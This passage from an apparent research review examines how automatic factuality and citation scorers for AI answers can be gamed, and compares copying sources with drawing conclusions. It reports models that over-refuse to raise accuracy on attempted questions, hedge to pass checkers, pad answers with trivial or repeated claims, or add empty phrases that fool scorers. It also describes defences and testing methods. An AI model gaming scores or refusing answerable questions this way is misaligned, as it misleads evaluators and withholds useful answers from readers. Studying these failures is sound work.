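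A refusal's effect on a model's score depends on whether it is counted as zero or left out. One model in Amatya and colleagues' comparison gave such short answers that many contained no claims. Its precision on one set of prompts was 0.101 with those answers counted as zero and 0.781 with them left out. Scores for short factual answers raise the same issue. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses accuracy over all questions as its main measure and warns that using only accuracy over attempted questions encourages a model not to answer. In an extreme case from Amatya and colleagues, a model's accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.00% to 5.71% while its correct answers fell from nine to two out of 500, because it now declined 93% of the questions. Its training reward gave 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal. If p is the chance of being right, answering has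 an expected reward of 3p − 1, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever p is below two thirds.

Hedging should help because any evidence for "the filters caused the fall in lead" is also evidence for "the filters may have caused the fall in lead", but not the other way round. A consistent checker therefore passes the hedged sentence at least as often. If the hedge raises the chance of passing from 0.85 to 0.97, a sentence that would on average have lowered a score of 0.95 now raises it.

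The grading instructions in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) treat "likely" and "often" as part of the claim, so exceptions don't count against a claim if the writer didn't say "always". This is fair to careful writers, but a claim hedged heavily enough will need no correction under these instructions, whatever the evidence. Other scorers may drop the hedge. *MedScore* lists missing conditions among the faults that appear when a model splits sentences into claims, and a claim without its condition is harder to support than the original.

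Few published studies have measured the size of the effect directly, by adding and removing hedges in otherwise identical answers and comparing the scores. Some figures labelled as hedging measure something else. For example, the "hedging rate" in *The FACTS Leaderboard* is the share of questions a model doesn't attempt.

Extraction also makes the treatment of conclusions unpredictable. Song and colleagues built VeriScore to extract claims about single events or states, but they note that some assertions can't be split that far without losing their context. They give the example of a claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A conclusion like this earns neither credit nor penalty if VeriScore drops it, but it lowers the score if VeriScore extracts it and no search result confirms it. The outcome may change between runs, since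 Amatya and colleagues got identical lists of claims from two runs for fewer than half of the responses.

### Two attacks on scorers

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained two models to write trivial or repetitive biographies. They wrote a handful of examples, had Mistral-7B generate more in the same styles, and fine-tuned the models on the results. They then scored the output with FActScore and with SAFE, which checks claims against web search. The percentages below are for Mistral-7B.

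| Scorer and subject | Ordinary answers | Trivial answers | Repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, biographies | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 |
| FActScore with Core | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 |
| SAFE, biographies | 61.7 | 84.8 | 80.6 |
| SAFE with Core | 61.3 | 29.6 | 14.5 |
| SAFE, medical questions | 83.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 |
| SAFE with Core | 71.3 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

The trivial style also raised GPT-2's FActScore to 82.2%, well above the score for ordinary biographies by Mistral-7B, a much stronger model. In another experiment, the researchers made about half of the supported claims in good biographies false, then appended trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

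Core, the proposed remedy, selects claims before the scorer checks them. It gives each claim c a weight of −log P(c | h), where h is a claim that holds for almost anyone, such as "this person exists", and a model estimates the probability. If there are several such claims, Core uses the one that gives the lowest weight. A claim with a probability of 0.95 has a weight of about 0.05, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of about 4.6. Core keeps the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another, so a repeat counts only once. It also removes claims that the near-universal claims already entail.

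Core works well against padding, though it lowered the scores of the ordinary medical answers by 12 points. It doesn't stop copied sentences from scoring well, because an informative one gets a high weight and then passes the checker. Core could also discard a valid calculation. The sentence with the two lead readings entails that lead fell by about 69%, so if each remains a single claim, Core treats one of them as redundant. Core would keep the causal conclusion about the filters, because the readings don't entail it, but that conclusion would still have to pass the checker.

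In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tried to manipulate the checkers' scores with two phrases that contain no facts about the subject. They derived the first, "the document discusses", from word pairs typical of high-scoring summaries. The second was a sentence they wrote asserting that the summary entails information in the document. They scored each phrase first alone in place of a summary, then appended to real summaries.

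A phrase on its own scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries with four of the scorers (SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck). Appending it raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error did. In one example, which the researchers picked because the increase was large, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

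They also appended random sentences from the source to summaries containing an error. With most of the scorers they tested, this raised the score, often by at least as much as fixing the error did.

GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a checker, barely reacted to the added phrases, but its weakness was that it relied on outside knowledge. When the source contradicted established facts, it scored an unsupported but true summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases. When the source was accurate, it made the corresponding mistake in 0.2% of cases. A checker like this might accept a sound inference by supplying the missing premise from outside knowledge, but it might also accept a true statement unrelated to the sources.

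Newer scorers still have some of these faults. Amatya and colleagues found in October 2026 that VeriScore credited repeated and irrelevant claims, and even bare song titles. In the same month, Pham and colleagues reported that a model trained against a 7-billion-parameter checker had come to produce sentences such as "A song was released." Neither group repeated the 2024 attacks, so it is unclear how much those attacks would gain against current scorers. Better checkers should give less credit to empty phrases, which exploit the checker's mistakes. They won't stop trivial or repeated claims from earning credit, because those claims are true and the problem is how the score counts them.

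### Testing a scorer with planted sentences

Before using a score for anything important, a developer can measure these incentives by adding known sentences to real answers. Pham and colleagues did something similar to choose instructions for a judge, a model that compares whole answers. They built pairs from the untrained models' answers and checked which answer the judge picked. With the chosen instructions, the judge picked a copied version over an authored one with the same content 47.2% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. It picked a padded answer 15.5% of the time, and an intact answer over one with a planted error 99.3% of the time. They didn't test added inferences, which a test for parroting needs to include.

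A fuller test could run as follows.

1. Collect about 100 questions that call for a conclusion, together with their sources and the system's real answers. Choose answers with a range of starting scores.
2. For each answer, write a copied, a vacuous, a hedged, a validly inferred and an invalidly inferred sentence. Keep them similar in length, and give the two inferences similar wording and the same citations, so that only their validity differs.
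3. Have two people who know the subject confirm the labels without seeing any scores, using a written rule about which background knowledge they may assume.
4. Add one sentence at a time, always in the same place, and score the answer with and without it. Repeat the scoring several times if the scorer's output varies.
5. Record the checker's verdict on the planted sentence as well as the change in the score.

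The checker's verdict on each planted sentence matters because the change in the score depends heavily on the score before the sentence was added. If 8 of 9 sentences already pass, a planted sentence that passes raises the score by 0.011 and one that fails lowers it by 0.089. The average change over such answers can look alarming even when the checker rejects few sentences. With 100 planted sentences of each kind, the pass rates have a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, and halving that margin takes 400 of each kind.

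Two comparisons are the most useful. The first is the pass rate for valid inferences minus the rate for invalid ones, which shows whether the checker can distinguish good reasoning from bad. If both rates are low, the score penalises all inference, and if both are high, it rewards invalid inferences too. The second is the average score change from adding a copied sentence minus the average change from adding a valid inference, which shows how much more the score rewards copying than reasoning. In the water plant example, a developer would want the causal conclusion to raise the score at least as much as another copy of the lead readings does, and would want the claim that the water is safe to drink to lower it.

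The vacuous and hedged sentences show how much the score rewards saying almost nothing. Under a plain average, a vacuous sentence that passes never lowers the score, so the test mainly shows how often the checker passes one. The developer should also plant the hedged claim without its hedge, since the difference between the two pass rates would supply the missing measurement of how much hedging helps. The developer can test repeated claims, irrelevant facts, refusals and phrases like "the document discusses" the same way with little extra work.

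## What readers gain and lose when answers copy their sources

Rewarding copied sentences matters to readers only if copied answers serve them worse. In a 2023 audit of four AI search engines by Liu and colleagues, citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. Raters also scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how helpful and informative it was. Engines with more accurate citations tended to score lower, an early sign that copied answers might serve readers worse. The correlation between citation precision and these scores was −0.96.

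### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues suspected that answers were copying their sources. When a citation supported its statement, raters pasted in the supporting sentences from the web page. The researchers then measured how closely the statement matched those sentences using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on shared word sequences.

| System | Citation precision | Perceived utility | Overlap with evidence (BLEU) |
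|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Bing Chat copied the most from its sources and cited them most accurately, but its answers seemed the least useful. One question, from an Oxford entrance exam, was whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Bing Chat copied statements from search results about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer didn't address the question.

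However, the correlation rests on only four points, one per system, even though each system answered up to 1,450 questions. The systems' utility scores also differ by at most 0.28. The correlation of 0.80 between copying and citation precision comes from the same four systems and depends heavily on Bing Chat. Among the other three, the correlation is about −0.4, and perplexity.ai, which copied least, had the second-highest precision. The audit gives a plausible account of Bing Chat in early 2023, but it can't establish a general rule.

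Later audits have found citation support ranging from very poor to fairly good. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) tested Google Gemini with its "double-check" feature in August and September 2024 and found that citations fully supported only 15.0% of its sentences. Most of the failures were sentences with no citation at all, so the figure is weak evidence of how accurate the citations were. The more recent audits by DeepTRACE and by Amani and colleagues also disagree with each other, and their methods differ too much to show a trend.

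### Summarization researchers met the problem first

Before chatbots cited web pages, researchers had noticed that automatic summaries made more errors as they moved away from the article's wording. In *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) had people judge the faithfulness of sentences from summarizers trained on two news collections. Summaries in CNN/Daily Mail stay close to the article, while those in XSum reword it heavily. The researchers left out exact copies, which are nearly always faithful. The PGC model scored 70% for faithfulness when trained on CNN/Daily Mail and 40% when trained on XSum.

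Some of that drop probably came from the training data, since almost 77% of XSum's reference summaries contain unsupported information. BERTSUM was an exception on CNN/Daily Mail. There, 39% of the three-word sequences in its sentences were new, against 13% for PGC, yet it scored 95% for faithfulness and made far fewer mistakes than PGC. A model's reliability therefore doesn't depend only on how much it copies.

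Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, removed the differences between models by making one trained model copy more or less as it wrote. For each copied run of L words, they multiplied the summary's probability by

2^(−L² / h²)

where a smaller h discourages copying more strongly. With h at 4, a four-word run halves the probability and an eight-word run divides it by 16. On CNN/Daily Mail, human raters found 94.8% of the sampled sentences factual when the researchers encouraged copying, 91.2% with no adjustment and 76.7% under the strongest penalty. The penalty may exaggerate the cost of rewording, because it forces a model away from the words it would normally choose.

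Dreyer and colleagues also proposed a score that gives some credit for rewording, (2F + A) / 3, where F is factuality and A measures how little the summary copies. Summaries with 76.7% factuality scored highest, at 74.7, while those with 94.8% factuality scored 66.5. That ranking might suit someone studying paraphrase, but few readers would prefer the less factual summaries.

### Comparing systems at equal levels of copying

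Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) found in *Faithful or Extractive?* that three automatic support scorers gave higher average scores to models that took more of their words from the article. A new method could therefore look more faithful merely because it copied more. To correct for this, they compared each system with a control that copies as much but has no special training for faithfulness.

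The researchers built the controls by sorting the training examples by how many of the summary's words came from the article, splitting them into quarters and training a model on each quarter. On Gigaword, a headline-writing task, the four models took 50.3%, 60.6%, 73.6% and 86.9% of their words from the article. Human raters scored their summaries 71.8%, 79.5%, 86.7% and 89.2% for faithfulness. A line joining these points gives the faithfulness expected from copying alone at each level of copying.

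For example, a method called Loss Truncation, which drops the training examples that the model finds hardest to predict, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%. But it also raised the share of words from the article from 76.1% to 79.6%. A control at that level would score

86.67 + (79.55 − 73.64) / (86.94 − 73.64) × (89.17 − 86.67) = 87.8

which is slightly better than Loss Truncation. The table gives the same comparison for other systems, with the control scores read off straight lines between the four points.

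| System | Words from the article | Faithfulness | Control at equal copying | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Training only on words that a factuality detector accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Ladhak and colleagues' selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

The selector takes one headline from each of the four control models and picks the least copied one that passes a trained checker. Its lead is modest for a sample of 200 headlines. Choosing by human judgments instead worked better, raising faithfulness to 98.0% with only 63.6% of the words taken from the article. So for nearly every article, at least one of the four models had written a faithful headline, often one that copied fairly little.

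A developer can use the same remedy for cited answers by prompting the existing system to copy to several degrees and plotting its support score against its share of copied words. A new system then gets credit only for how far it scores above that line. This corrects for wording but doesn't measure reasoning. "Lead levels came down" and "The filters probably worked" might share equally few words with the documents about the water plant, but only the second draws the conclusion the resident asked for.

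### The case for copying

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, argue that models should copy more from their sources. They have in mind readers such as patients with a rare disease, or clinicians who know little about it, who can't tell whether a paraphrase has changed the source's meaning. They also argue that a copied passage is its own evidence and needs no separate attribution system.

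They start from a pattern in RAGTruth, the set of human-labelled answers that Pham and colleagues also used. Across six models' answers to 839 questions, the models that copied more text, and in longer stretches, had fewer unsupported words. Six models is a small sample, but Pham and colleagues' comparison of individual sentences supports the same pattern, so the basic observation is sound.

Long and colleagues then trained small models to copy, using only 365 questions with their source passages:

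1. A large model, DeepSeek-V3, writes six answers to each question. Three come from ordinary prompts and three from prompts that demand heavy copying.
2. Filters remove answers with low scores for support, copying, relevance or fluency. Two checkers, AlignScore and MiniCheck, measure support.
3. A judge model compares the remaining answers in pairs, looking for altered facts and false connections between facts, and ranks them.
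4. If the question has a known answer, the researchers append it to the best copying answer and append wrong answers to the other copying answers.
5. Direct preference optimization trains the small model to prefer the best answer to the others.

The main test, FaithEval, uses passages that contain deliberately false statements and counts an answer as correct if it matches the passage. Llama-3-8B scored 92.8% after this training, while the best rival method scored 80.2% with 18,000 training examples. The trained models also did better when the passages were true. On questions that require chaining several facts, Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 71.2% to 91.9%.

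### Better grounding or a better score?

Some of this is clearly better grounding. The accuracy tests require a single-letter answer, so a model can't pass them by copying sentences, and they don't use a support checker. The gain on chained facts is also evidence that training on copied text doesn't have to damage reasoning.

The FaithEval results probably overstate the advantage, because 241 of the 365 training questions came from that benchmark (the researchers excluded those from the test). On ConFiQA, which supplied none of the training questions, Llama-3-8B scored 5 to 9 points higher than the best rival that also hadn't trained on it.

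It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from copying. When Long and colleagues left out the appended answers, accuracy often fell almost to that of the untrained model. Leaving out the copying answers also hurt, so both parts helped. The full method teaches a model to copy the evidence and then commit to a conclusion, not just to repeat the evidence. A rival method that took 98.9% of its words from the passage gave the expected answer on FaithEval only 17.9% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the trained model, which took 84.4% of its words from the passage.

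The evidence for the copying prompts themselves is weaker, because it relies partly on AlignScore and MiniCheck. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to extract and reorder source sentences raised its average support score from 71.9 to 91.0. The copying equation predicts a rise like that even if the model understands its sources no better.

Another prompt let the model add short transitions between the copied sentences. It raised DeepSeek-V3's support score from 71.9 to 80.5 but lowered its judge-model rating from 1,477 to 1,390, on a scale where the average is 1,500. Support scores also rose and ratings fell for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-72B. This may be because the transitions connected true sentences in false ways that the checkers missed. But the judge also had instructions to penalize unsupported "new conclusions", so it may have rejected some valid connections too.

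The benefit nearly disappeared where the evidence was hard to interpret. PubMedQA contains medical questions on which experts either agreed at once or had to negotiate an answer. The copying training raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the first group from 75.5% with an ordinary prompt to 86.9%, but only from 48.9% to 51.3% on the second. Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse on the second group after training. Long and colleagues explain that the passages for these questions may contain no fragment that settles the answer. They also acknowledge that a model trained this way can reproduce its source's mistakes. The FaithEval result itself measures how readily a model accepts false passages.

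### How people rate quotations and paraphrases

Worledge and colleagues compared copying with rewording more directly. They had GPT-4 write answers made mostly of quotations, then revise each one in three ways. The paraphrase kept all the information. The "entailed" version could drop details and draw conclusions that followed from the quotations, and the "abstractive" version could add information. Thirty-one paid annotators rated the answers to questions from a set of 480.

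| Version | Average length in words | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences without full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 10% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 11% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 15% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 24% |

Annotators checked quotations fastest. They took over 40% longer to verify a paraphrased sentence, even though it contained the same information. Faster checking helps a lawyer or a nurse who has to check everything, but it is less useful to the many readers who never open a citation.

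The entailed version was usually more useful. When a quoted answer got less than the top rating for utility, its entailed version got the top rating 89.6% of the time. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer and the paraphrase only named the directors and described one as Argentine and the other as British, while the entailed answer began with "No".

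This failure, which Worledge and colleagues call "premises without the conclusion", is parroting in the sense used here. It appeared in 52.5% of the less useful quoted answers to questions that required multi-step reasoning, but in 10% or fewer for the other kinds of question, so the harm depends heavily on what the reader asks.

In the entailed version, 15% of sentences lacked full support, compared with 10% in the quoted version. That is a small loss of support in exchange for a direct answer, though the annotators rated only how useful an answer seemed and didn't check whether it was correct. The method probably helped keep support high, since GPT-4 chose its quotations first and wrote the conclusion from them. When GPT-4 answered without sources and a separate tool added citations afterwards, only 43.4% of the sentences had full support.

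An exact quotation can also mislead. In one case, GPT-4 quoted a web page as saying that the right to property in India is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The page was a quiz, and the sentence was a statement students had to judge true or false, so it wasn't presented as fact.

### Losing the link to the source

Copying also lets readers find an answer's sentences in the original document. Many systems shorten the retrieved text before the model reads it, and Mody (2026) tested how this affects citations in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. One method, RECOMP, replaced the passages with summaries about 8% as long. The model's citations had a precision of 0.86 when the checker compared its answers with those summaries, but only 0.12 when it compared them with the original sources.

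When the system selects whole sentences, each one can still be traced to its source. Citation precision stayed between 0.43 and 0.49 as the space for retrieved text shrank from a half to a tenth of the original, fairly close to the 0.51 for the full text. But the answers lost much of their content. The share of expected short answers they contained fell from 0.34 with the full text to 0.19 with a tenth of it.

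Mody warns that these figures depend on a single entailment model, which was used both to search for the original sentences and to score the citations, and that nobody has calibrated its outputs against human judgments. The search also required a single source passage to entail each piece of the summary, so it could reject a correct sentence that combined two passages. A second checker gave similar precisions of 0.78 and 0.13 on 100 of the questions, so the gap seems real, but its size is uncertain.

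### When to quote and when to conclude

A system should quote its sources if a reader who had all the relevant source sentences, and believed them, would have their answer. If the reader would still have something to work out, the system should state the conclusion and quote the evidence beside it.

| Task | What the answer should contain |
|---|---|
| Legal wording | The exact clause, with any exceptions and definitions it depends on |
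| A standard dose | The source's figure, unit and patient group, word for word |
| Locating a passage | The passage and where to find it |
| Explaining a medical record to a patient | A plain paraphrase beside the original wording |
| Comparing two treatments | A judgment on how they differ, with the figures behind it |
| Diagnosis | The likeliest causes, with the findings for and against each |
| Resolving a conflict between sources | Which account is more credible and why, with both quoted |

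Many tasks need both quoting and reasoning. If a drug's label gives a dose per kilogram, the system should quote that dose exactly and then calculate the amount for the patient's weight. For the resident asking about the water plant, it should quote the two lead readings and then say that the filters are the most likely cause of the drop in lead.

Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation for high-stakes work in which the sources are already usable as written, such as helping lawyers find and read documents. High stakes are a good reason to show the source's words, but readers still need a conclusion. A doctor choosing between two treatments needs a comparison, which two accurate quotations about separate trials may not provide.

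To score answers, a developer could sort the evaluation questions into those that the sources answer outright and those that need a conclusion the sources don't state. For the first group, a plain support score is reasonable, and a reward that withholds credit from copied sentences could make the answers worse. For the second, the developer should first check whether the answer contains a conclusion, because an answer can get a perfect support score without one. Sometimes the right conclusion is that the sources don't settle the question, and usually no source states that either.

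## Comparing research reports on citation accuracy and on synthesis

Benchmarks for deep research agents often score each report separately on citation accuracy and on synthesis. Citation accuracy is whether the cited sources support the report's claims, and synthesis is how well the report connects its sources and draws conclusions from them. If accurate citation came at the expense of reasoning, the agents with the most accurate citations should tend to write the least insightful reports. The published results allow a rough test of this.

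### How DeepResearch Bench scores a report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 systems on 100 research tasks written by specialists. For the citation score, a model extracts each statement with the web page it cites, merges duplicates and decides whether that page on its own supports the statement. Citation accuracy is the share of these statement-page pairs that pass, and "effective citations" is the average number that pass per task. Statements without a citation are not counted.

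A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores the report's quality in four steps.

1. It sets weights for comprehensiveness, depth (or insight), instruction-following and readability, depending on the task.
2. It writes detailed criteria for each of the four, also with weights.
3. It reads the report beside a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion.
4. The final score is the report's total divided by the sum of the two totals. On a 100-point scale, 50 means that the judge rated the two reports equally.

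Du and colleagues remove the citation formatting before judging, because long citations can distort the judge's scores. The judge therefore can't easily tell whether an insight has a source. In a report on the water plant, uncited claims that the filters probably worked or that the water is now safe to drink could each raise the depth score, and the citation check wouldn't cover either one.

### Do the two rankings agree?

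Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same n systems agree:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones usually give something near 0.

In DeepResearch Bench, the rank correlation (ρ) between citation accuracy and depth is −0.31, based on squared rank differences that sum to 892. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because two unrelated rankings of 16 systems would produce a ρ at least 0.50 from zero about one time in twenty. But depth correlates positively with the number of effective citations (ρ = 0.73). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the most accurate citations (94.0%) but ranked 14th for depth, with fewer than ten effective citations per report. Gemini Deep Research ranked first for depth, with 111 effective citations per report, but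 11th for accuracy.

Comparing related models removes some of the differences between companies.

| Change of model | Depth | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet | 22.8 to 37.7 | 94.0% to 93.7% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o | 22.6 to 27.6 | 85.0% to 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-4.1 | 20.8 to 25.4 | 84.6% to 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to Pro | 26.7 to 29.8 | 81.9% to 81.8% |
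| Perplexity Sonar to Sonar Pro | 27.5 to 34.3 | 74.4% to 78.7% |
| Sonar to Sonar Reasoning | 27.5 to 36.7 | 74.4% to 48.7% |
| Sonar Pro to Sonar Reasoning Pro | 34.3 to 36.1 | 78.7% to 39.4% |

In the first five rows, the stronger model gained depth with little or no loss of accuracy. Perplexity's reasoning models are the exception, and their accuracy fell a long way. They may have drawn more conclusions that no single page supports, or just attached citations carelessly, and we can't tell which from the scores.

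### Right, wrong and unverifiable claims

*MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark from the developer MiroMind, tests 13 systems on 70 text tasks. An agent searches for evidence on each claim in a report, rather than checking the report's own citations, and labels the claim right, wrong or unknown. A separate judge scores synthesis, including insight. The table shows five of the systems.

| System | Insight | Right | Wrong | Unverifiable | Average share right |
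|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 80.3 | 3,746 | 161 | 673 | 81.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 Deep Research | 79.8 | 3,702 | 595 | 1,256 | 65.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro Deep Research | 76.6 | 4,039 | 526 | 1,068 | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 74.3 | 3,335 | 170 | 496 | 83.3% |
| Manus-1.6-Max Wide Research | 54.8 | 1,972 | 191 | 459 | 72.6% |

The rankings differ most for Kimi and Manus. Kimi came second for synthesis but 11th for factuality, while Manus came last for synthesis and sixth for factuality. Across all 13 systems, the correlation between the two measures (ρ) is 0.42. However, MiroMind entered three of its own systems, and all three placed in the top four on both measures. Without them, ρ falls to 0.01.

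Ten of the systems also did 30 tasks with attachments such as images and spreadsheets. On those tasks, ρ is 0.92, compared with 0.58 for the same ten systems on the text tasks. Six of the ten have factuality scores within 1.7 points of each other, so small changes in score could change their order.

Systems that made more claims tended to get a smaller share of them right (ρ = −0.37). However, MiroThinker-H1 made more claims than Grok Deep Research and got fewer wrong (161 of about 4,600, compared with 368 of about 3,000).

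As in VeriScore, an unverifiable claim counts as a failure here, even if it is a sound new conclusion. Excluding unverifiable claims raises OpenAI's share to 95.1%, MiroThinker-H1's to 95.9% and Kimi's to 86.2%. The correlation with synthesis hardly changes (ρ = 0.48), so Kimi ranks low partly because it makes more outright errors, not just because original conclusions are penalized.

### Changing only the model

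Commercial products differ in their search tools, instructions and report length as well as in their models. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) removes most of these differences by running eight models in the same agent on the same fixed document collections. Each task requires the agent to combine a user's files with web pages, and the paper excludes tasks whose main conclusion could be found with a single public search.

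Factual accuracy here is the share of claims that their cited source supports, and a judge model scores depth. The rankings by accuracy and by depth nearly match, with a rank correlation (ρ) of 0.98 for collections of 64,000 tokens, 0.93 for 128,000 and 0.88 for 512,000. The most likely explanation is that more capable models both report their sources more accurately and reason better from them. GPT-5.1 judged depth and most of the factual claims, so some of the agreement could also come from using the same judge.

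The scoring formula can affect the results as much as the systems being compared. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) scored each citation 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. The table shows the average of these scores and the share of citations with full support. Subtracting the average from the fully supported share gives the share with no support.

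| System | Insight, out of 4 | Average support | Full support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.38 | 0.55 | 69% | 14% |
| Gemini | 3.22 | 0.46 | 55% | 9% |
| OpenAI | 3.01 | 0.49 | 71% | 22% |
| Perplexity | 2.96 | 0.42 | 56% | 14% |

The correlation with insight is 0.8 for average support and 0 for full support, even though both measures come from the same verdicts. OpenAI has the most citations with full support and also the most with none, because few of its citations have partial support. A yes-or-no checker would not show this pattern. With only four systems, neither correlation is strong evidence, since even identical rankings would occur by chance one time in 24.

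| Benchmark | Systems | Citation or factuality measure | ρ with depth, insight or synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 16 | Citation accuracy | −0.31 |
| Du and colleagues | 16 | Effective citations | 0.73 |
| *MiroEval*, text tasks | 13 | Share of claims right | 0.42 |
| *MiroEval*, without MiroMind's systems | 10 | Share of claims right | 0.01 |
| *MiroEval*, tasks with attachments | 10 | Share of claims right | 0.92 |
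| Xie and colleagues | 8 | Claims their source supports | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| Fan and colleagues | 4 | Average or full support | 0.8 or 0 |

These results show no general trade-off between accurate citation and synthesis. When only the model changes, the two rise together, probably because both depend on the model's capability. Among commercial products, the two have no consistent relation.

A support score may be unsafe to optimize even if systems that score higher on it also show more depth. Every model could lose depth when pushed to copy more, while stronger models still do better on both measures. Comparing finished systems would then show a positive correlation but not the loss within each model. Detecting that loss requires an experiment that varies how much one model copies.

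### Dependence on a single source

A report can have accurate citations and still be little more than a summary of one document. Dong, You and colleagues (2026), in *Super Research*, measure this risk in two ways:

source dominance = 100 × (1 − H / log₂ n)

narrative monopolization = 100 × (sections citing the most widespread source) / (all sections)

Here n is the number of sources and H is the entropy of the citations, which is highest when every source is cited equally often. Lower scores are better for both dominance and monopolization. If a report cites four sources seven times, once, once and once, its dominance is 32. If it cites only two sources, five times each, its dominance is 0, the best possible score, even though both sources may appear in every section. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an example, with the lowest dominance of the nine systems measured (2.1) but the highest monopolization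 (65.4).

Dong and colleagues also score logical consistency, the share of expected overall conclusions that a report reaches and connects to underlying facts. Across the nine systems, those that relied less on one source throughout the report tended to score higher (ρ = 0.68). This fits the idea that synthesis needs several sources, but neither measure detects whether a report merely restates them, since a report could score very well on both by copying one sentence from each of fifty pages.

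They also describe "defensive summarization", in which many citations back safe generalities, and say that two OpenAI agents combine high objectivity with the lowest usefulness. But their own results rank the two agents ninth and tenth of 12 for objectivity. The usefulness test is still a good way to detect vague reports, because a model has to answer exam questions using only the report, and a hedged report contains little information it can use.

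### What reports most often leave out

Written criteria can test directly whether a report draws the conclusion its reader needs. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, had people with strong technical backgrounds write 2,593 criteria for 101 questions. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. A judge model gives it 1 if the report meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

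sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

Some criteria cover implicit requirements, which an informed reader would expect without asking. Others cover synthesis, for example whether a report on several studies identifies a common trend instead of listing their results. Separate criteria cover references and communication.

Gemini Deep Research scored 67.7%, OpenAI's agent 66.4% and Perplexity's 56.6%. Between 45% and 50% of the failures were on implicit requirements and synthesis, and far fewer were on references and communication. All three systems did worse on questions that needed longer chains of reasoning.

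That 45% to 50% is a share of all failures, so it depends partly on how many criteria each category has, and implicit requirements are among the largest categories. It doesn't mean that reports failed half of the synthesis criteria. Still, a citation check would miss most of these failures, because they concern content missing from the reports.

Writing criteria for every question is expensive. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead derives criteria for whole types of research from 3,079 expert-written Chinese financial reports. The criteria cover the analyses a report delivers as well as the facts it mentions. Two judging pipelines ranked ten agents in much the same order (Kendall's τ, another measure of rank agreement, was 0.87). But because the criteria come from past reports, a new report may get no credit for a useful conclusion that those experts didn't think to include.

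### How far to trust an insight score

Most insight scores come from a judge model, and several things besides insight could affect them.

- **Length.** Sharma and colleagues found correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for two of their three agents. Longer reports may meet more criteria because they contain more, or the judge may simply favor them. The bias could also run the other way, as Fan and colleagues suspect it did for Gemini. Its reports were the longest and did well on several separate qualities, yet got the lowest overall score.
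- **The choice of judge and reference.** In DeepResearch Bench, Gemini Deep Research came first, a Gemini model was the judge, and the reference reports came from Gemini Deep Research. Fan and colleagues adjusted their judge's instructions to match human scores on reports from Qwen's agent, which then came first for insight.
- **Small differences.** In the same study, the judge's quality scores for individual reports differed from the human average by 0.72 points out of 4 on average, while the four systems' insight scores span only 0.42. Averaging over 100 reports reduces random error but leaves any consistent bias in place.
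- **Missed changes.** Dong and colleagues removed one to three facts from reports, or added some. A judge model's score moved in the right direction only 15% to 22% of the time. Their own measure managed 57% to 80%, but it had an advantage because it looks for the same facts they had added or removed.

A confident tone might also raise insight scores. None of these comparisons varied tone while keeping content the same, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

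In Du and colleagues' human study, the judge's choice of the better of two reports matched the experts' choice 71% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (68%). When *MiroEval* replaced its GPT judge with a Gemini model, overall scores rose by 13 to 17 points but the ranking stayed the same. Judge scores therefore seem adequate for finding large differences between whole reports, but they are weak evidence that a particular insight is sound.

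### Reading a results table

Before calling one system better than another, a reader should look for these columns.

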